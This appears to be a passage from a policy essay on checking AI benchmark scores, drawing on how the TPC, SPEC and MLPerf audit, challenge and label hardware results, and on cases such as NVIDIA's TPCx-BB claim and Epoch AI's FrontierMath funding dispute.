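Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold information, but a developer can keep its prompt private and still disclose that the harness added a search tool and that it tuned the prompt on 40 practice tasks. If nobody outside the company can obtain the harness, the developer should label the 71% as a score that outsiders cannot repeat and say which reviewer saw the code. Outsiders can repeat the Base score because it used a public harness, which is another reason to report both scores.

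Some providers hide a model's full reasoning from customers, partly because rivals could train their own models on it. No row in the sheet reveals that reasoning. Inspect can produce a summary of each task that leaves out the conversation and the model's output but keeps the score, the token count and the limit that stopped the run. But these summaries include the question and the correct answer, so an evaluator with a private benchmark would have to remove both. Log headers also need checking before publication because they list the parameters of each step in the harness, which could include the secret prompt.

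Preventing misuse is the best reason for the reviewer-only tier. If LedgerFix tested cyberattacks instead of spreadsheets, an attacker could use the tuned prompt and the successful transcripts as instructions. The developer should still publish the budget, since an attacker with access to the model could learn through trial and error how many tokens an attack takes.

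## Having the result checked, challenged and corrected

A disclosure sheet is only as reliable as the person who fills it in. If Wren 2's developer ran the whole peak test five times and reported only the best run, readers would have no way to tell. The hardware benchmark bodies have someone other than the submitter review results. The TPC has an auditor check them before publication, SPEC relies mostly on members questioning one another's results, and MLPerf has competitors inspect one another's code.

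### The TPC's auditors

The TPC's policies (2024) require somebody to certify that a result complies with "the spirit and letter" of the benchmark before the TPC lists it. For the larger "enterprise" benchmarks, an independent auditor must do this. For "express" benchmarks, which come with ready-made test software, the TPC's *Submission Checklist* also allows review by a board of at least three people drawn from the TPC's members. The board normally has ten working days to review a result, and nobody may review their own company's result.

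Auditors are individuals, not firms. Candidates normally have to score at least 85% in a written exam, work alongside an existing auditor and pass an interview before the members vote on them. The vendor picks an auditor from the TPC's list before starting its performance runs, and the auditor decides how thorough the audit should be. A full audit may require a visit to the test site, while a later one may cover only what has changed. A score far above earlier ones is a reason to look more closely. Auditors concentrate on how the vendor ran the test, and the vendor remains responsible for the accuracy of its disclosures.

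The vendor files its documentation on the day it announces the result. Other members have 60 days to challenge any part of it. If the system is not yet on sale, they have until 60 days after it becomes available to challenge anything they couldn't examine earlier. The vendor has seven days to answer a challenge. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, a board of seven member representatives hears both sides and recommends a ruling, and the full membership votes on it. The review continues even if the vendor withdraws the result.

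Under the rules of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a result fails if its violations together changed the performance or price figures by more than 2%. Some violations are serious whatever their effect on the score, such as using a database that doesn't work as a real business would need it to. If the TPC rules that a violation is insignificant, the result stays on the list, but the vendor must add a note within 30 days that explains the violation and estimates its effect.

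### SPEC's raw files and labels

SPEC has no auditors for its processor benchmarks. Testers can publish results without submitting them to SPEC, as long as they follow its rules. Submitted results go through peer review, which usually takes two weeks (SPEC, 2024). The main reviewer should not come from a company whose technology affected the score. A tester who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the steering committee and then to SPEC's board.

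For results published elsewhere, the main safeguard is any member's right to demand the raw files. SPEC explains the value of this right with a hypothetical case. Company A claims a score of 1000, a member asks for the files, and Company B notices that A used 50 chips. B's machine scores 999 with only 25 chips, and B can say so publicly. A's score may be accurate, but B's machine does about twice as much work per chip. Similarly, if an AI developer beats a rival by one point using eight attempts to the rival's one, the rival has the strongest reason to check how the score was obtained.

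A tester can avoid the demand for raw files by clearly marking the score as an estimate. SPEC allows this because chips take years to design, and companies plan around expected scores long before they have a chip to test. The label must be easy to see. SPEC's examples of unacceptable graphs include a three-metre poster with tiny "est." marks in light grey on dark grey. SPEC does not allow estimates of energy use, because manufacturing differences between individual parts affect how much power a system draws. AI developers could use the same label for scores they have projected from smaller compute budgets.

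If SPEC finds that a result on its website broke the rules, it keeps the page but replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant, and gives the reason at the top. The tester may add a note about how it fixed the problem. SPEC's graphics groups also publish a *Non-Compliant Results History*, in which an asterisk marks results that the submitters themselves reported as non-compliant, including results from IBM and Compaq.

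The TPC is less open than SPEC about withdrawn results. It marks them on its public list for 120 days and then removes them, after which only members can look them up. SPEC's practice would suit AI better, because people copy AI scores into tables and articles that stay online for years. Someone who checks the source of an old score should find any correction there.

### MLPerf's competing reviewers

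MLPerf requires competing submitters to review each other's work. MLCommons ranks the submissions by number of results and pairs neighbours in the ranking, so each submitter reviews at least one other. All submitters hand in their code and logs by the same deadline. Reviewers then have a week to file objections, which must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee decides on the objections in the second week, and submitters fix their code in the third. MLCommons publishes all the results at once in the fourth week.

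Submitters to the closed division also run compliance tests on their own systems and have to explain anything suspicious. The 2024 version of the MLCommons rules required three of these tests for an older image-recognition model but none for two newer models, the text model GPT-J and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

If the committee can't agree on an objection, the submitters vote, and they may vote on their own results. MLCommons calls this a "balance of interests" because each company's competitors also vote. TPC members may also vote on cases involving their own companies. The balance is weaker when many of the voters sell machines built around one supplier's chips, because they all benefit if that supplier looks good.

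After publication, any MLCommons member can still object, but only if correcting the fault would lower the result by more than 5%. Companies can use MLPerf benchmarks without having their results reviewed, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to put "unverified" next to each unreviewed score.

| | TPC | SPEC CPU | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before publication | auditor, or a review board for express benchmarks | optional peer review | compulsory review by other submitters |
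| Who can challenge | any member | any member | other submitters, then any member after publication |
| Time limit | 60 days, or longer if the system is not yet on sale | none stated | one week, then only for effects above 5% |
| Result that fails | withdrawn, with a public notice for 120 days | page stays, scores become "NC" | fixed, moved to the open division or withdrawn |

### The TPC's dispute with NVIDIA

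In June 2020 NVIDIA announced that its DGX A100 systems had broken the record on TPCx-BB, an express benchmark that mixes database queries with machine learning. It said they were 37 times faster than the previous record holder on the smaller version of the test and 19.5 times faster on the larger one. NVIDIA had not submitted an official result, so neither an auditor nor a review board had examined the claim. Datanami's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that the TPC objected publicly on 27 January 2021, about seven months after the announcement.

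Chris Elford, who chaired the TPC's subcommittee for the benchmark, said NVIDIA had rewritten the queries in Python to run them on its graphics chips, although testers must run the TPC's software unmodified. The benchmark measures how long a system takes to load the database, run 30 queries in a row, and run several series of queries at once. As Elford understood it, NVIDIA had counted only the 30-query run. He also faulted NVIDIA for comparing prices with those of official results. Elford said all this would have been fine if NVIDIA had clearly stated how its test differed from the real one.

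NVIDIA denied wrongdoing. It said that it had changed the test to run on graphics chips, that the improvements were real, and that it was working with the TPC on an official submission.

The improvements may well have been real, but the announcement didn't show how much of them came from the chips. The TPC deliberately leaves its queries unoptimised, because real queries usually are unoptimised, and the new versions may have been more efficient on any hardware. Elford also worked for Intel, a competitor of NVIDIA. Anyone can check the objections against the rules, so this doesn't make them wrong, but it shows why a company might distrust a benchmark body run by its rivals.

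The TPC's current policies require anyone who publishes results from an altered test to put "Derived from" before the benchmark's name and state that the results are not comparable with official ones. The policies also prohibit them from using the official performance measure. AI evaluators could use the same label when they change a benchmark's tasks or grading. A note beside the score is probably enough for a small change, such as Epoch AI's omission of a few unreliable tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

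### What checking costs and what it misses

The TPC charges members $1,250 to file an enterprise result and $500 for an express one. Non-members pay $2,500 and $750. The vendor also pays the auditor at a rate they negotiate. Both the filing fees and the fines for breaking TPC policies are trivial compared with what vendors spend on the tests. The fine for a major violation is usually $500 to $2,000, and at most $10,000 for a member that has had another major violation of the rules on quoting results in the previous four years. The TPC can also announce the violation in a press release or start proceedings to expel the member, which vendors probably fear more than the fines.

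Even careful checks miss problems, and the TPC warns that an audit "does not guarantee compliance". SPEC had published more than 2,600 results before it ruled against the Intel compiler used to produce them. Reviewers can see which compiler and flags a tester used, but not an optimisation hidden inside the compiler. Reviewers of AI evaluations would have the same difficulty with a model trained on the test questions, because its disclosure sheet could be accurate in every row and still not show that training.

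Faults in AI evaluations can take a long time to discover, so evaluators should not copy the TPC's time limit on challenges. Once a TPC result has passed review, members can reopen it only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with its pricing or availability. That rule makes sense for a body with few staff and results that soon go out of date. But if researchers discover after a year that a model was trained on a benchmark's answers, the benchmark's maintainers should still correct the score.

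Strict rules might also drive companies away, but there is little evidence that they do. The TPC introduced its express class in 2013, which suggests that it wanted a cheaper route than a full audit, though its policies don't give the reason. MLPerf requires peer review, yet participation held steady and the number of results almost tripled between 2021 and 2022. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v1.1 Results* (2021) reports over 1,800 results from 20 organisations. A year later there were nearly 5,300, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons* (2022), which names 21 of the contributors.

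Participation in MLPerf's optional power measurements may have fallen. There were over 350 measurements in 2021 and about 2,400 in 2022, but insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) mentions just two power submissions, from Lenovo and GATEOverflow. One submission can contain many measurements, so these numbers don't show the size of any drop. MLCommons invited more companies to measure power when it released the v5.1 results. Disclosures that matter for AI scores, such as the token cap and the number of attempts, should be compulsory, since they take almost no effort to report and developers might otherwise stop providing them.

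### Who could check AI scores

AI scores are in one respect easier to check than hardware scores, because anyone with an account can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, as Epoch AI did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond. A TPC auditor may have to visit the machine. ARC Prize runs its official tests itself, on unpublished tasks, so a developer can't pick its best run to report. METR and government bodies such as AISI can test some models before release if developers give them access.

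None of these groups does the whole job of a TPC auditor. A rerun can't show how many versions a developer tried before picking one, and outsiders can't rerun an internal harness. ARC Prize verifies scores only on its own benchmarks. AISI mainly studies whether models are dangerous, so it doesn't check most of the scores in a launch announcement.

Rerunning everything is also expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 altogether, more than 140 times the TPC's highest filing fee. A verifier also has to allow for chance differences between runs, so the TPC's 2% limit would reject many honest results.

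Reading transcripts costs much less. If a developer had wrongly marked ten of Wren 2's 200 base runs as successes, an auditor who read 40 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. To look for unreported runs, the auditor could compare the sheet with the developer's usage records. If the records show 410 million tokens used on LedgerFix at the base settings, five times the figure on the sheet, the developer probably ran the test five times.

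Competitors could do some of the checking, as they do in MLPerf. They know which tricks to look for and can afford the reruns. But AI developers would be much less willing to show rivals an unreleased model's harness than chip companies are to share benchmark code. Rivals could review the settings and the scores for each task, and an independent auditor could review the code.

Rivals' scores need checking too, because developers often put them in their own launch tables and have no reason to make rivals look good. Under TPC rules, a company that tests a competitor's product without permission must wait 60 days before publicising the result, and members can object that it didn't make an honest effort to get the best score. Sixty days is too long for AI, where a new model may overtake both systems in that time. A week would still give the rival a chance to point out a wrong effort level or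 a missing tool.

### Who pays the checker

TPC vendors choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient. The TPC limits this by certifying auditors, who can lose their certification if they pass bad results. Most organisations that test AI models have no such body overseeing them, so readers have to judge the testers' independence.

Epoch AI faced a dispute over OpenAI's role in its FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI funded the benchmark's creation and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI first acknowledged the support in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI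 was keeping a separate set OpenAI had not seen.

When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had claimed. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. Epoch AI's funding from OpenAI evidently did not stop it from publishing an unflattering result. But if the score had matched OpenAI's claim, readers would have needed to know about the funding to judge how strongly the match supported the claim.

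Other evaluators avoid direct payment but still depend on developers. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although some have given it free access and computing credits. AISI is publicly funded, but it needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might not get access to the next model.

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose that every evaluation report include a card stating who the auditors are, what they covered, how they tested, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports examined for the paper left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the level of access to the model. An audit card can't make an evaluator independent, but it takes little effort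 to prepare and would have revealed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath from the start.

A stronger remedy is a board that oversees the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu and colleagues, compares auditing in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and argues that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable. The results of an audit depend on who may carry it out, what access they get and what happens afterwards. A board could accredit evaluators, as the TPC does, and also assign them to developers and pay them from a common fund, so that an evaluator would lose nothing by reporting a low score. Developers would probably still have to provide most of the money, so the board would need members they can't appoint or remove.

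### Rules without a licence

The hardware benchmarking bodies can enforce their rules because companies have agreed to them. SPEC's licence requires everyone who publishes a result to follow the rules or call the result an estimate. The TPC controls its name as a trademark and requires users of its software to accept a licence. Members also pay dues, which fund reviews. Most AI benchmarks are free to download, run and quote, and their maintainers have neither a contract with AI developers nor money for auditors. EU and California law don't make up for this lack of contracts and funding.

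Maintainers control their own leaderboards, and some control unpublished test questions. They could list a score only if the developer provides a disclosure sheet and agrees to supply logs within ten working days. They could also keep the benchmark free but reserve a name for reviewed results. Anyone could then publish a score on LedgerFix, but only a reviewed one could be called "LedgerFix Verified". SPEC similarly requires comparisons to make clear which numbers comply with its rules.

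A developer could ignore the scheme and announce its 71% score anyway. The label would matter only if readers came to expect it, as buyers of database systems came to expect TPC results. Large customers could speed this up by asking for verified scores when they compare models, and journalists could write "unverified" beside scores that haven't been verified.
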